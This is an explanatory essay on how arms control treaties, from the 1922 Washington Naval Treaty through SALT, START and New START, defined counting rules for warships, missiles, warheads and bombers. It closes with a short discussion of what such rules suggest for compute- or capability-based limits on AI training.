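# Counting rules in arms control and what they offer for limits on AI

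## What a counting rule is and why a limit needs one

A counting rule is an agreed procedure for turning evidence both sides can obtain into the number they compare with a treaty limit. Arms control agreements need such rules because a state can seldom see everything its rival has promised to limit, and seldom wants to reveal everything it has. The counted number often differs from the real quantity of weapons, material or capability, and negotiators have often accepted the difference on purpose.

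*Arms Control May Be Different on Paper and on the Ground*, a New York Times article, described an official photograph of an American B-52 long-range bomber with its full load of 14 cruise missiles and six gravity bombs, a total of 20 nuclear weapons. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, counted that bomber as one warhead. The treaty allowed each country 1,550 warheads, but by some estimates the article cited, the two countries could deploy about 1,300 more than their combined limit of 3,100 and still comply.

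Comparisons between treaties have the same gap. The US State Department fact sheet *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* put the new warhead limit 74% below that of the 1991 START Treaty and 30% below that of the 2002 Moscow Treaty, but the parties counted warheads differently under each treaty. Experts whom The New York Times consulted thought that, under some configurations, the two sides could deploy nearly as many warheads as the 2002 treaty permitted, in which case most of the 30% cut would have come from the change in counting.

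A figure of 1,550 on its own also doesn't specify whether a warhead counts if it is in a storage bunker or on a missile under repair, or how the other side would know. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) describes the treaty's definitions and counting rules as helping to calculate "the number of warheads that count under the treaty limits", which is a narrower count than the total number of warheads.

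A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first minutes of flight and then coasts to its target on an arc. The strategic treaties cover land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). A launcher is the silo, vehicle or submarine tube that holds and fires the missile. A re-entry vehicle is the part of the missile that carries one warhead back through the atmosphere. Many missiles carry several, and if the missile can send each to a separate target, they are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). A heavy bomber is a long-range aircraft that the parties count alongside the missiles. National technical means are the satellites and other remote sensors of its own that a state uses to check a treaty without entering the other's territory.

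### The five parts of a counting rule

A complete counting rule specifies the unit the parties count, which items fall under the rule, how much each one counts, what evidence settles that value, and how the rule can be changed. New START, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), contains all five.

New START set limits in more than one unit. Each country could have up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on or counted for them, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. The older *START Treaty* (State Department) counted a deployed missile and its launcher as one unit, and separately capped throw-weight, roughly the payload mass that the missiles could lift, at 3,600 metric tons. New START also had to define what counted as one missile. For missiles that travel in pieces, it counted the first stage as the missile. For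 missiles that travel in sealed canisters, the parties presumed that a canister held a missile from the time it left the plant where it was loaded until someone launched the missile or took it out for elimination, so inspectors did not have to open it.

The boundary determines which objects belong to the class and when they enter and leave it. New START listed the existing types by name, among them the American B-52H and the Russian Tu-160, and excluded missiles that a party had developed and tested solely to intercept objects above the Earth's surface. A new silo came under the treaty when builders first installed and closed its door, and a new bomber when its airframe first left the assembly building. A satellite has some chance of photographing either event. The restriction to "deployed" warheads mattered most. The Associated Press, in *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear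 risks* (2026), put the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 warheads each, so most of the warheads in both countries fell outside the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads.

The parties can either measure an item's value or agree on it. New START did both. It counted the re-entry vehicles actually on each missile, but counted each bomber as one warhead regardless of what it carried. Assigning a fixed number in this way is called attribution. A hypothetical force of 400 ICBMs with one re-entry vehicle each, 240 SLBMs with four each, and 60 bombers would use all 700 places for deployed missiles and bombers. Its counted total would be 400 + 960 + 60 = 1,420, which is under the warhead limit. If every bomber carried 20 weapons, the force would actually carry 400 + 960 + 1,200 = 2,560.

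The available evidence constrains what a counting rule can count. Satellites can show how many silos a country has but not what is inside a missile's nose cone, and the earliest agreements had little else to rely on. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how the United States and the Soviet Union first monitored each other by satellite and later added declarations and on-site inspections. Under New START, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, such as satellites, supplied data for a shared database, and admitted inspectors to its bases to confirm the declared numbers. Such a count covers only what the inspectors know to look at. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, at first concentrated on the sites that states declared,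 and according to Baker, its inspectors repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

Finally, someone must be able to change the rule. New START's parties could amend the treaty itself only by the same procedure that brought it into force. A joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, could agree on changes to the protocol that did not affect substantive rights or obligations. If one side believed the other was developing a new kind of strategic weapon, it had the right to raise the question in the commission, but the other side did not have to agree that the weapon counted.

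### An early example: warship tonnage in 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total weight of five powers' battleships: 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It also limited any new battleship to 35,000 tons. A ship's weight depends on what is aboard, so the powers had to choose a loading condition. They chose "standard displacement". The treaty text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), defines this as the ship fully manned and ready for sea, with ammunition and stores, but "without fuel or reserve feed water on board" (feed water supplies the boilers). *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), on the naval-history blog Naval Gazing, attributes the omission to geography. American ships had to cross the Pacific, while Italian ones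 could stay in the Mediterranean. Suppose the American ship needed 5,000 tons of fuel and the Italian 2,000. If fuel counted, a 35,000-ton limit would leave the American designer 30,000 tons for hull, engines, guns and armour, and the Italian 33,000. With fuel excluded, both have 35,000, although the American designer still has to fit larger tanks. No ship ever put to sea in the standard condition, which was defined for counting.

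### Four tests for a rule

Four questions help in judging any counting rule. Do both sides get the same number from the same evidence? Does the number rise and fall with the threat the parties fear? Is gaming the rule more trouble than it is worth? Does the rule still work when the technology changes?

Standard displacement was hard for rivals to check. The treaty provided for no inspections, and each power reported its own new ships' tonnage, length, beam and draft (the depth of hull under water). From the three dimensions a rival could work out only a range. A hull 600 feet long, 100 feet wide and 30 feet deep in the water would displace about 51,400 tons if it were a rectangular box, at 35 cubic feet of seawater to the ton. A real hull fills only part of that box, and the treaty did not require anyone to report what percentage. At 60% the ship would weigh about 30,900 tons, and at 65%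 about 33,400. A navy could also report a false draft. Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide perhaps 30% of excess weight this way before the cheating became obvious, but this is a rough judgement with no calculation behind it. Ships already complete in 1922 kept their old national ratings, so a single navy list mixed two scales. Sir Cyril Cobb asked in the House of Commons whether the Admiralty would re-rate the pre-war ships, since the new method would considerably reduce their recorded tonnage (Hansard, 1929).

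The B-52 rule passes this first test easily, because two observers who agree on the number of bombers must agree on the number of warheads. It does poorly on the second, because loading 19 more weapons onto the aircraft does not change the count. Leaving out fuel had a similar effect in 1922. A battleship needs fuel to cross an ocean, and Japanese planners had to consider an American fleet off Japan. The powers dealt with distance in another part of the bargain, in which Japan accepted a lower tonnage than it wanted in return for a ban on new bases and fortifications across most of the western Pacific. A number that tracks the danger badly can still be useful if the drafters notice what it misses and cover that in another clause.

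Gaming means following the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. The United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, into aircraft carriers under a special limit of 33,000 tons, but could not make effective ships at that weight. The treaty also allowed up to 3,000 tons of extra protection against air and submarine attack on existing ships. American officials argued that this allowance covered the conversions too, and for most of their careers the two ships were recorded at 33,000 tons while displacing 36,000. This required only an argument and gained 9% per ship. Exploiting the bomber rule was harder, since a country needed an actual bomber for every set of uncounted weapons, and each bomber took one of the 700 places that a missile could have filled. Japan broke the tonnage limits outright, which is cheating and falls under the evidence part of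 the rule.

The 1922 treaty committed the powers to a conference after eight years to consider what new technical developments required. Standard displacement held up well. In 1930 the London treaty, the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, kept it for surface ships and added a separate definition for submarines, which also left out lubricating oil, fresh water and ballast water. An extra definition was enough because ships could still be measured by weight, but it would not be enough for a rule whose unit had lost its connection with military power.

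### Terms for limits on AI

Baker gives examples of AI agreements that would need counting rules. One would require a count of capability, because developers would have to stop training a model once its ability to carry out cyberattacks reached a set level on an objective benchmark. Another would require a count of an input, because an independent auditor would have to approve a training run in advance if, for instance, it used more than some amount of computation.

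An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor designed to do the huge numbers of multiplications and additions that neural networks require. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second performs 8.64 × 10^19 in a day, so anyone who knows how many chips were used, for how long and at what average speed can calculate the total number of operations.

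Developers use that computation for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Inference is running a model to produce output, for instance to answer a user. The same chips can do all three. Reinforcement learning also includes inference, because the model has to produce an attempt before the software can score it. A limit on training therefore has to specify which inference counts as training, which a limit on chips doesn't need to do.

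The fourth test is harder to meet for AI than it was for battleships. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, and Baker notes that a computation threshold would ideally change over time to keep covering high-risk development. Parties to an AI agreement would regularly use the procedure for changing the rule.

### The agreements and their status

No treaty now limits American and Russian strategic weapons. According to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service report, the two governments agreed on 3 February 2021 to extend New START for five years, and the treaty allowed no second extension. On-site inspections had already stopped in 2020. In *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), which marked six months without the treaty on 5 August 2026, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington had declined a Russian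 offer to keep the limits. Lewis and Stein (2026) discuss the first period in decades without a bilateral cap in *(Just Like) New START is Over*.

On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) found no timetable in their declaration, and the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits on arsenals. The table also includes the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) and the two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

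| Agreement | What the parties or inspectors counted | Dates | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Launchers of ICBMs and SLBMs | Signed 1972 | Expired 1977 |
| SALT II | Missile launchers and heavy bombers, with lower limits for those with MIRVs | Signed 1979 | Never entered into force |
| START I | Deployed missiles with their launchers, heavy bombers, attributed warheads, throw-weight | Signed 1991, in force 1994 | Expired December 2009 |
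| New START | Deployed missiles and bombers, warheads, launchers | Signed 2010, in force 2011 | Expired 5 February 2026, no successor |
| CFE | Tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters | Signed 1990, in force 1992 | Defunct in practice: Russia withdrew in 2023 and NATO members suspended it |
| IAEA safeguards | Nuclear material, by type and weight | Required of non-nuclear-weapon states by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature 1968 | In force |

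## Choosing what to count: launchers, missile types and warheads

Anyone drafting a limit must first choose what to count. In 1972 American and Soviet negotiators had to rely almost entirely on satellites, so they counted launchers. Over the next four decades they turned to missile types and then to warheads. This brought the count closer to the weapons themselves but required evidence that satellite photographs could not provide.

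### SALT I: counting launchers

The Interim Agreement of May 1972 barred both countries from starting new fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July. The commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) puts the number of launchers then operational or under construction at 1,054 for the United States and an estimated 1,618 for the Soviet Union. Neither figure appears in the agreement's articles. A freeze on construction does not need an agreed starting total, because each country only has to check satellite images for new digging.

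The parties did set numerical limits for submarines. The United States could have up to 710 launch tubes on 44 submarines, but had to retire an older launcher for each tube beyond 656. The Soviet Union could have up to 950 tubes on 62 submarines, with the same requirement for each tube beyond 740. The parties verified compliance by satellite, without on-site inspections, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022).

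This worked only for fixed launchers. The American delegation wanted to ban land-mobile ICBMs because they would be hard to verify. The Soviet delegation refused, and the agreement did not cover them. The United States could only declare that it would consider deploying them inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

A launcher count also does not measure the size of the missile. The parties therefore agreed not to increase silo dimensions "significantly", which they took to mean by more than 10–15%, but they did not say whether this applied to one dimension or to each. Widening a silo by 15% at the same depth adds 32% to its volume, while increasing both diameter and depth by 15% adds 52%. SALT II replaced the phrase with a 32% limit on the increase in internal volume, which each country could divide between depth and diameter.

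The biggest omission was the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had tested MIRVs by the time the talks opened in late 1969, about five years ahead of the Soviet Union according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*. The State Department (1972) confirmed in its letter submitting the agreement to President Nixon that the United States could still convert its launchers to carry two types of missile with MIRVs, the land-based Minuteman III and the submarine-launched Poseidon. The office of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, forecast in its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) that the Minuteman force would grow from about 1,100 re-entry vehicles to about 2,100 with no new launchers.

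The Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces the force data that the two delegations agreed on for SALT II. The United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers and 656 submarine launchers in 1972, a total of 1,710, and the same numbers in November 1978. By then 550 of the ICBM launchers and 496 of the submarine launchers were for missiles with MIRVs. With three re-entry vehicles on each Minuteman III and ten on each Poseidon, those 1,046 launchers could deliver 550 × 3 + 496 × 10 = 6,610 warheads.

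The Soviet Union then did the same. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* records that in March 1973 the CIA director, James Schlesinger, said the Soviet Union had not yet tested a MIRV. He said its bigger missiles could carry about 12,000 re-entry vehicles with American technology, though he thought it would choose fewer. Kissinger told the meeting that instability came from "the number of accurate MIRVs on each launcher" rather than the number of launchers. By June 1979 the Soviet Union had 608 ICBM launchers and 144 submarine launchers for missiles with MIRVs.

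The negotiators had tried to limit MIRVs directly. According to the briefing notes, the United States wanted to limit their testing and deployment. The Soviet Union preferred to limit production and deployment, but would not accept the on-site inspections needed to verify those limits. The United States also had a lead in MIRVs to protect. The notes defend the agreement against its critics partly on the grounds that it interrupted Soviet programmes without restricting the American MIRV programme.

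### SALT II: counting by type

At the 1973 meeting, Kissinger estimated that the United States had perhaps a year and a half to get control of Soviet MIRVs. He expected the Soviet Union to start testing them after that, which would make an agreement impossible to verify. SALT II, which President Carter and General Secretary Brezhnev signed in 1979, dealt with this verification problem by counting all missiles of the same type the same way.

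Under the type rule in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), a missile type counted as MIRVed if a country had flight-tested it with two or more independently targetable re-entry vehicles, even if the country had also flown it with one. Any launcher that contained or launched such a missile counted as a MIRV launcher. So did every other launcher of the same type, except those for testing and training.

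The Congressional Research Service (1982) gives the rule's nickname, "Once MIRVed, all MIRVed", and the American argument for the rule. The Soviet Union had tested three of its missiles, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, both with single warheads and with MIRVs. Nobody could tell from outside which version was in a given silo, so the United States argued for presuming the larger load. The rule overstated the threat from any silo that held a single-warhead missile, but two observers with the same test records and photographs would get the same number. It was also hard to game, because one MIRV test could bring hundreds of launchers under the lower limits.

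The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (American Presidency Project) limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. Within that total, up to 1,320 could be MIRV launchers or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. At most 1,200 of those could be missile launchers, including no more than 820 for ICBMs.

Launchers that looked alike were a harder problem. In October 1972 the Soviet Union had 120 launchers for an older missile, the SS-11, at two fields called Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, according to an American intelligence estimate published by The Black Vault. The Soviet delegation later agreed to count all SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 launchers as MIRVed but wanted an exception for these two fields, Iklé told Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. Carter insisted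 on counting every launcher there. He argued that it was difficult to establish which ones had MIRVs, according to the Soviet side's account in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The Soviet side agreed, and the treaty names both fields. The parties also agreed that any launcher built or converted for MIRVed missiles from then on must look different from the outside.

Aircraft had to meet a stricter test, because the same airframe can serve as a bomber, a tanker or a patrol plane. An aircraft of a heavy bomber type was left out of the count only if it had "functionally related observable differences". These are features that the other side can see with its national technical means and that indicate whether the aircraft can perform a heavy bomber's mission. A stripe painted on a tanker would not qualify, because the tanker could still carry bombs. Removing the equipment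 for holding and releasing bombs would qualify only if the change was visible from outside. The Soviet Union promised to give 31 Myasishchev aircraft used as tankers such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

SALT II still counted an SS-17 launcher the same as an SS-18 launcher, although the SS-17 had been tested with four re-entry vehicles and the SS-18 with ten. To keep the number per missile from growing further, the parties barred each existing ICBM type from carrying more re-entry vehicles than it had been tested with. The maximum for Minuteman III was seven, although the United States had deployed it with no more than three and promised to keep to three. The 550 Minuteman IIIs therefore carried at most 1,650 warheads, but would have carried 3,850 at the tested maximum.

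Counting launchers also left out spare missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* described a Soviet exercise in reloading as many as forty SS-18 silos, and argued that a limit on launchers almost encouraged countries to break out of it with extra missiles. SALT II did prohibit rapid-reload systems and storing more than one missile per launcher at launch sites, but the article conceded that the exercise may not have violated the letter of the treaty. The United States never ratified SALT II, though both countries said they would observe it.

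### START I: a number for each missile type

START I made the warhead a unit of account. Instead of counting warheads one by one, the parties multiplied the number of deployed missiles of each type by a fixed number of warheads for that type. They had agreed these numbers in a Memorandum of Understanding attached to the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1992) lists three warheads for Minuteman III, ten for the American Peacekeeper and the Soviet SS-18, and eight for the submarine-launched Trident I and Trident II.

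The State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* set a limit of 6,000 attributed warheads, with no more than 4,900 on ballistic missiles. It limited heavy ICBMs to 1,540 warheads and 154 launchers. These two limits were equivalent because the only heavy ICBM was the SS-18, which counted as ten warheads.

Most of the numbers matched the highest load the type had carried in a flight test, but some came from bargaining. Minuteman III and the Soviet SS-N-18 submarine missile had both flown with seven re-entry vehicles, and each counted as three. The Soviet Union, however, had to count the difference of four for each SS-N-18 against an allowance described below.

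For a new type of missile, the attributed number was the highest number of re-entry vehicles in any of its flight tests. The treaty also counted simulated releases, because a missile with MIRVs manoeuvres before each release and a country could rehearse those manoeuvres without releasing anything. If a missile released six re-entry vehicles in a test and made the manoeuvres for two more, the test counted as eight. Manoeuvres for releasing decoys did not count if they looked different from those for releasing re-entry vehicles.

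The other side learned about these manoeuvres partly from telemetry, the measurements a missile broadcasts by radio during a test. SALT II had already forbidden encrypting telemetry where this impeded verification. START I's annex of definitions, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, also defines "encapsulation" as recording the data on board and recovering it afterwards without broadcasting it.

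A country could still have tested a large missile with a few warheads and added more later. START I therefore set a minimum warhead count for many new missile types. The parties took 40% of the missile's throw-weight, divided it by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle flown on that type, and rounded down. Suppose a new missile can lift 2,000 kg and its lightest re-entry vehicle weighs 150 kg. Forty per cent of the throw-weight is 800 kg, and 800 ÷ 150 is 5.3, so the missile counts as carrying at least five warheads even if its owner has tested it with only three.

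### Downloading, with a worked example

Attribution alone would have given a country no credit for removing warheads from its missiles. START I allowed some credit through downloading, in which a country declared fewer warheads on missiles of an existing type and the attributed number fell. The negotiators restricted this heavily, because a country could put back what it had taken off:

- Each country could download by at most 1,250 warheads in total at any one time.
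- The United States could download Minuteman III and two other types. The Soviet Union could download two types besides the SS-N-18.
- Reductions on those other types could not exceed 500 warheads altogether, or four per missile.
- ICBMs of one type with different attributed numbers could not share a base, and submarine missiles of one type with different numbers could not share an ocean.
- The owner had to destroy the platform that held the re-entry vehicles and fit a new one. This applied to every downloaded Minuteman III, and to other types if the reduction was more than two.

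The Soviet Union used most of its allowance at once. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* lists 672 counted warheads on SS-N-18s in September 1990, or 224 missiles at three warheads each. Each missile used four warheads of the allowance, so together they took up 896 of the 1,250.

The same source gives the American totals for July 1998, when ballistic missiles were counted as carrying 6,227 warheads and the final limit was 4,900. Suppose the United States had first eliminated the launchers for its oldest missiles, Minuteman II and Poseidon. This would have removed 321 warheads and left 5,906, which is 1,006 over the limit. It could not then have downloaded all 650 Minuteman IIIs from three warheads to one, because that would have removed 1,300 warheads and the downloading allowance was 1,250. Suppose instead that it left the 150 Minuteman IIIs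 at one base with three warheads each, reduced the other 500 to one, and reduced every Trident I from eight to seven.

| Missile | Number deployed | Attributed warheads each | Counted, July 1998 | Counted after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacekeeper | 50 | 10 | 500 | 500 |
| Minuteman III at one base | 150 | 3 | 450 | 450 |
| Minuteman III at other bases | 500 | 3, reduced to 1 | 1,500 | 500 |
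| Minuteman II | 1, eliminated | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Poseidon | 32, eliminated | 10 | 320 | 0 |
| Trident I | 192 | 8, reduced to 7 | 1,536 | 1,344 |
| Trident II | 240 | 8 | 1,920 | 1,920 |
| Total | | | 6,227 | 4,714 |

The downloading totals 1,000 + 192 = 1,192 warheads, which is within the allowance, and the 192 on Trident I are within the separate cap of 500. This would have left 1,286 warheads under the limit of 6,000 for heavy bombers, which had their own attribution rules. Without downloading, the United States would have had to give up another 126 Trident missiles to get below 4,900.

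The Air Force followed this pattern at a different base. It removed two of the three warheads from each of the 150 Minuteman IIIs at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, according to *MIRV*, a page on a website about the Minuteman missile.

### New START: counting what is mounted

Attributed numbers became less accurate as the two countries dismantled their Cold War forces. In July 1998 START still counted 866 warheads in Ukraine, 514 of them for ICBMs, although Russia had already removed all the real ones. The attributed warheads stayed in the count until Ukraine destroyed the missiles, silos and bombers. The United States removed its last Peacekeeper missiles in 2005 but did not destroy the 50 silos. According to the Congressional Research Service, an intact silo still counted as if it held a missile with its attributed warheads, so the 50 silos added 500 warheads that no longer existed.

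New START therefore dropped attribution for missiles and counted the re-entry vehicles mounted on each one. The number could differ between two missiles at the same base, and it could change during the life of the treaty. Conventional warheads on ballistic missiles also counted, so inspectors did not have to establish whether a re-entry vehicle was nuclear. The Congressional Research Service attributes the looser approach partly to American interest in flexibility and partly to the fact that the two governments worried less about elaborate cheating in 2010 than their predecessors had in the 1980s.

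Suppose a country had 400 Minuteman III ICBMs with one re-entry vehicle each and 240 Trident II SLBMs with four each, or 1,360 re-entry vehicles in all. START I would have attributed 400 × 3 + 240 × 8 = 3,120 warheads to these missiles. Even if the country had used the whole downloading allowance of 1,250, the count would have been 1,870, which is 510 more than the missiles carried. Under New START, the count would have been 1,360.

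The accuracy of New START's warhead count depended on declarations. Under START I, a country could check most of its rival's total by counting silos and submarines and multiplying the missiles they held by the number of warheads the treaty assigned to each type. A satellite cannot distinguish a Trident with four warheads from one with eight, so under New START each side declared its total, and inspectors picked a few missiles at random and checked them against the declared figures.

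New START also left much more room for reloading than START I. The missiles in the example have 3,120 − 1,360 = 1,760 empty warhead places. START I had capped such places at 1,250 for downloaded missiles and required the destruction of many of the old platforms. New START had no such cap, and it did not limit warheads or spare missiles in storage. The United States took the last MIRVs off its Minuteman IIIs in 2014, but in August 2020 the Air Force launched an unarmed Minuteman III with three test re-entry vehicles. New START did not prohibit putting several warheads on a missile, as noted by Geoff Wilson, an analyst quoted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Multiple Reentry Vehicle Tests of Minuteman III Uncommon* (2020).

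Christopher Ford (2010), in *The "New START" Agreement*, objected to the White House's description of the treaty as cutting arsenals by a third. He pointed out that a country could meet the limit by moving warheads from missiles to bunkers, so the treaty did not require either stockpile to shrink. Ford did not think this made the treaty bad. In his view, treaties mostly record reductions that governments are already willing to make, and he cared more about transparency than about the totals.

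A stronger argument for counting mounted warheads is that each one a country removes lowers its total. If a missile counts as eight warheads whatever it carries, its owner gains nothing under the limit by removing four, unless a downloading clause gives credit for the removal. Also, while New START was in force, a country that reloaded its missiles beyond 1,550 warheads would have had to declare a violation or risk an inspector opening one of the altered missiles.

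This defence depends on the treaty being in force. Since New START expired in February 2026, Russia and the United States have been free to refill the empty places on their missiles, and neither has a right to inspect the other's missiles to check.

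## Giving bombers an agreed number of warheads

An inspector can look under a missile's nose cone and count the re-entry vehicles, but a count of the nuclear weapons mounted on bombers would normally give zero for every bomber. Neither the United States nor Russia keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate. The weapons are kept in storage, some of them on the same base as the bombers.

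The parties instead had to agree on how many warheads to count for each bomber. They wrote three different rules between 1991 and 2010, and the treaty they signed in 2002 had none.

### START I: ten, eight or one

A cruise missile flies to its target under its own power, so a bomber can release it from far away. START I gave its highest warhead counts to bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles. The treaty text published by the State Department counts each American bomber of this kind as ten warheads and each Soviet one as eight. The treaty let the United States equip a bomber for at most 20 of these missiles and the Soviet Union for at most 16, so the agreed numbers were half the maximum load.

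The discount applied only to the first 150 American and the first 180 Soviet aircraft. Each additional bomber counted as the largest number of long-range cruise missiles its type and variant was equipped to carry, so the 151st American bomber could add 20 warheads to the count, while the 150th added only 10. The two allowances were nearly equal. The American aircraft would count as 150 × 10 = 1,500 warheads and could carry up to 3,000, while the Soviet aircraft would count as 180 × 8 = 1,440 and could carry up to 2,880.

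Every other nuclear bomber counted as one warhead, no matter how many bombs or short-range missiles it could carry. The parties therefore needed a way to tell the two kinds apart. If any bomber of a type was equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, every bomber of that type counted as equipped for them unless it lacked the equipment and could be distinguished from those that had it. Each country had to exhibit its bombers so that the other's inspectors could confirm the differences and the maximum loads. The two kinds could not share an air base, and a country had to store its long-range cruise missiles at least 100 km from the bases of bombers not equipped for them.

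The rule usually undercounted bombers' warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* gives the American total under START I in July 2009 as 5,916 warheads, including 1,052 for 206 bombers. The bomber figure fits 94 bombers counted at ten warheads each and 112 counted at one. Counting full loads on the B-52s and B-2s would have raised the American total to more than 7,000.

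The rule could also overcount. In July 1998, according to the Arms Control Association, START I still attributed warheads to Ukraine that were not there, including 352 for bombers, or 44 aircraft at eight each.

### START II: what the aircraft is equipped to carry

START II, which the United States and Russia signed in January 1993, replaced the discount with a figure close to full capacity. Each bomber would count as the number of nuclear weapons that any aircraft of its type or variant was equipped to carry, and this number would include bombs and short-range missiles as well as long-range cruise missiles. The parties listed the values in a memorandum: 20 for the B-52H, 12 for the older B-52G, and 16 each for the B-1B and B-2. Russia's Tu-160 (NATO name Blackjack) would count as 12. The Tu-95 (Bear) had two main cruise-missile variants, the H6, which would count as six, and the H16, which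 would count as 16.

Inspectors could check these values without seeing a weapon. Each country had to exhibit one bomber of every listed type and variant within 180 days of the treaty taking effect. Up to ten inspectors had two hours to examine the weapons bay and the parts of the exterior that could carry weapons. The country could cover the rest of the aircraft. Inspectors could make the same checks on any bomber at a base during an ordinary inspection. To change a value, a country had to give 90 days' notice and exhibit an altered aircraft.

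The change mattered most for bombers that START I had counted as one warhead each. In September 1990 the United States had 95 B-1s, which counted as 95 warheads. At 16 each, they would have counted as 1,520. However, START II let each country exempt up to 100 bombers from the warhead limit by declaring them conventional, provided they had never counted as carriers of long-range nuclear cruise missiles. The 95 B-1s could therefore count as zero. Exempted bombers did not need rebuilding, but they did need their own bases, crews who did not train for nuclear missions, and some difference visible by satellite.

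Counting by equipment became a problem for the US Air Force when it planned for START III, a proposed treaty with a limit of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *For Bombers, Does START Equal Stop?* (2000) set out the Pentagon's arithmetic. Land-based missiles would take 500 warheads, submarine missiles 1,344, and 21 B-2s with eight weapons each another 168. That left fewer than 500 for the B-52s, enough for 75 of them declared at six weapons each, or 450 in total. But the nuclear and conventional versions of the B-52's cruise missile looked the same from the outside, so a B-52 declared at six could carry only six missiles of either kind, and the Air Force used the conventional ones in wars. Its chief of staff, General Michael Ryan, asked a Senate committee for "counting-rule relief".

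Negotiators never concluded START III, and START II never entered into force because Russia made it conditional on the survival of a separate treaty on missile defences, from which the United States withdrew in 2002.

### The Moscow Treaty: no agreed rule

The 2002 Moscow Treaty required each country to get down to between 1,700 and 2,200 "strategic nuclear warheads" by 31 December 2012, but did not define the term. The Congressional Research Service explains that Russia wanted rules like those in START I, and by some reports wanted to count the maximum load of every missile and bomber. Under such rules, the forces the United States planned to keep would have counted as nearly 4,000 warheads, because the total would have included submarines in overhaul, submarines converted to conventional weapons, and bombers assigned to conventional units. Russia conceded in May 2002.

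The United States then announced its own method, in a definition that Secretary of State Colin Powell submitted with the treaty and that the U.S. Senate's *The Moscow Treaty* (2002) reproduces. It counted warheads on missiles in their launchers, and bomber weapons on the aircraft or in storage at bomber bases, apart from a few spares. Russia never said publicly which warheads it counted, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) At a Glance*. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *No SORT after START* (2009), a post on a specialist website, says that Russia never accepted the American definition.

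Under the American method, a bomb left the count when the Air Force moved it from a bomber base to a central depot. The nuclear-weapons analyst Hans Kristensen wrote in 2010 that the United States had moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles this way over the previous five years. The moves made loading the bombers take longer, but the weapons still existed, and Russia had no agreed right to check where they were.

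The lack of a rule caused less trouble than it might have because the two countries never had to compare their totals under the treaty. It set no interim limits, so the first comparison would have come at the end of 2012, but New START replaced the treaty on 5 February 2011.

### New START: one per bomber

The next negotiators set out to count real warheads. Semenov (2021), in *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations*, reconstructs the talks on bombers largely from leaked American diplomatic cables. Russia first proposed counting bombs and cruise missiles only when they were on the aircraft. The Americans replied that bombers would then always count as carrying zero warheads, and that a country could keep any number of weapons at its air bases. They proposed also counting the weapons in the bases' storage areas and letting inspectors verify the count.

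Counting the warheads at bomber bases was hard because the two countries stored their weapons differently. The United States kept cruise missiles at its bases with the warheads already inside. Russia kept its warheads separately, at special facilities that were not part of the bases. A count at the bases would therefore have included only American weapons. The Americans offered to count only missile bodies, but the Russian military objected that a country could easily move these in and out. American negotiators then worked on a plan to move surplus missiles to central depots far from the bombers, but Russia would not accept the cost of transport and new buildings.

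Anatoly Antonov, who led the Russian delegation, privately raised another difficulty. The storage areas also held items that inspectors had no right to see. The hosts would have to cover them, and the covers would make inspectors suspect cheating. His delegation was more interested in the aircraft and wanted the parties to convert or eliminate bombers, since "warheads cannot fly on their own".

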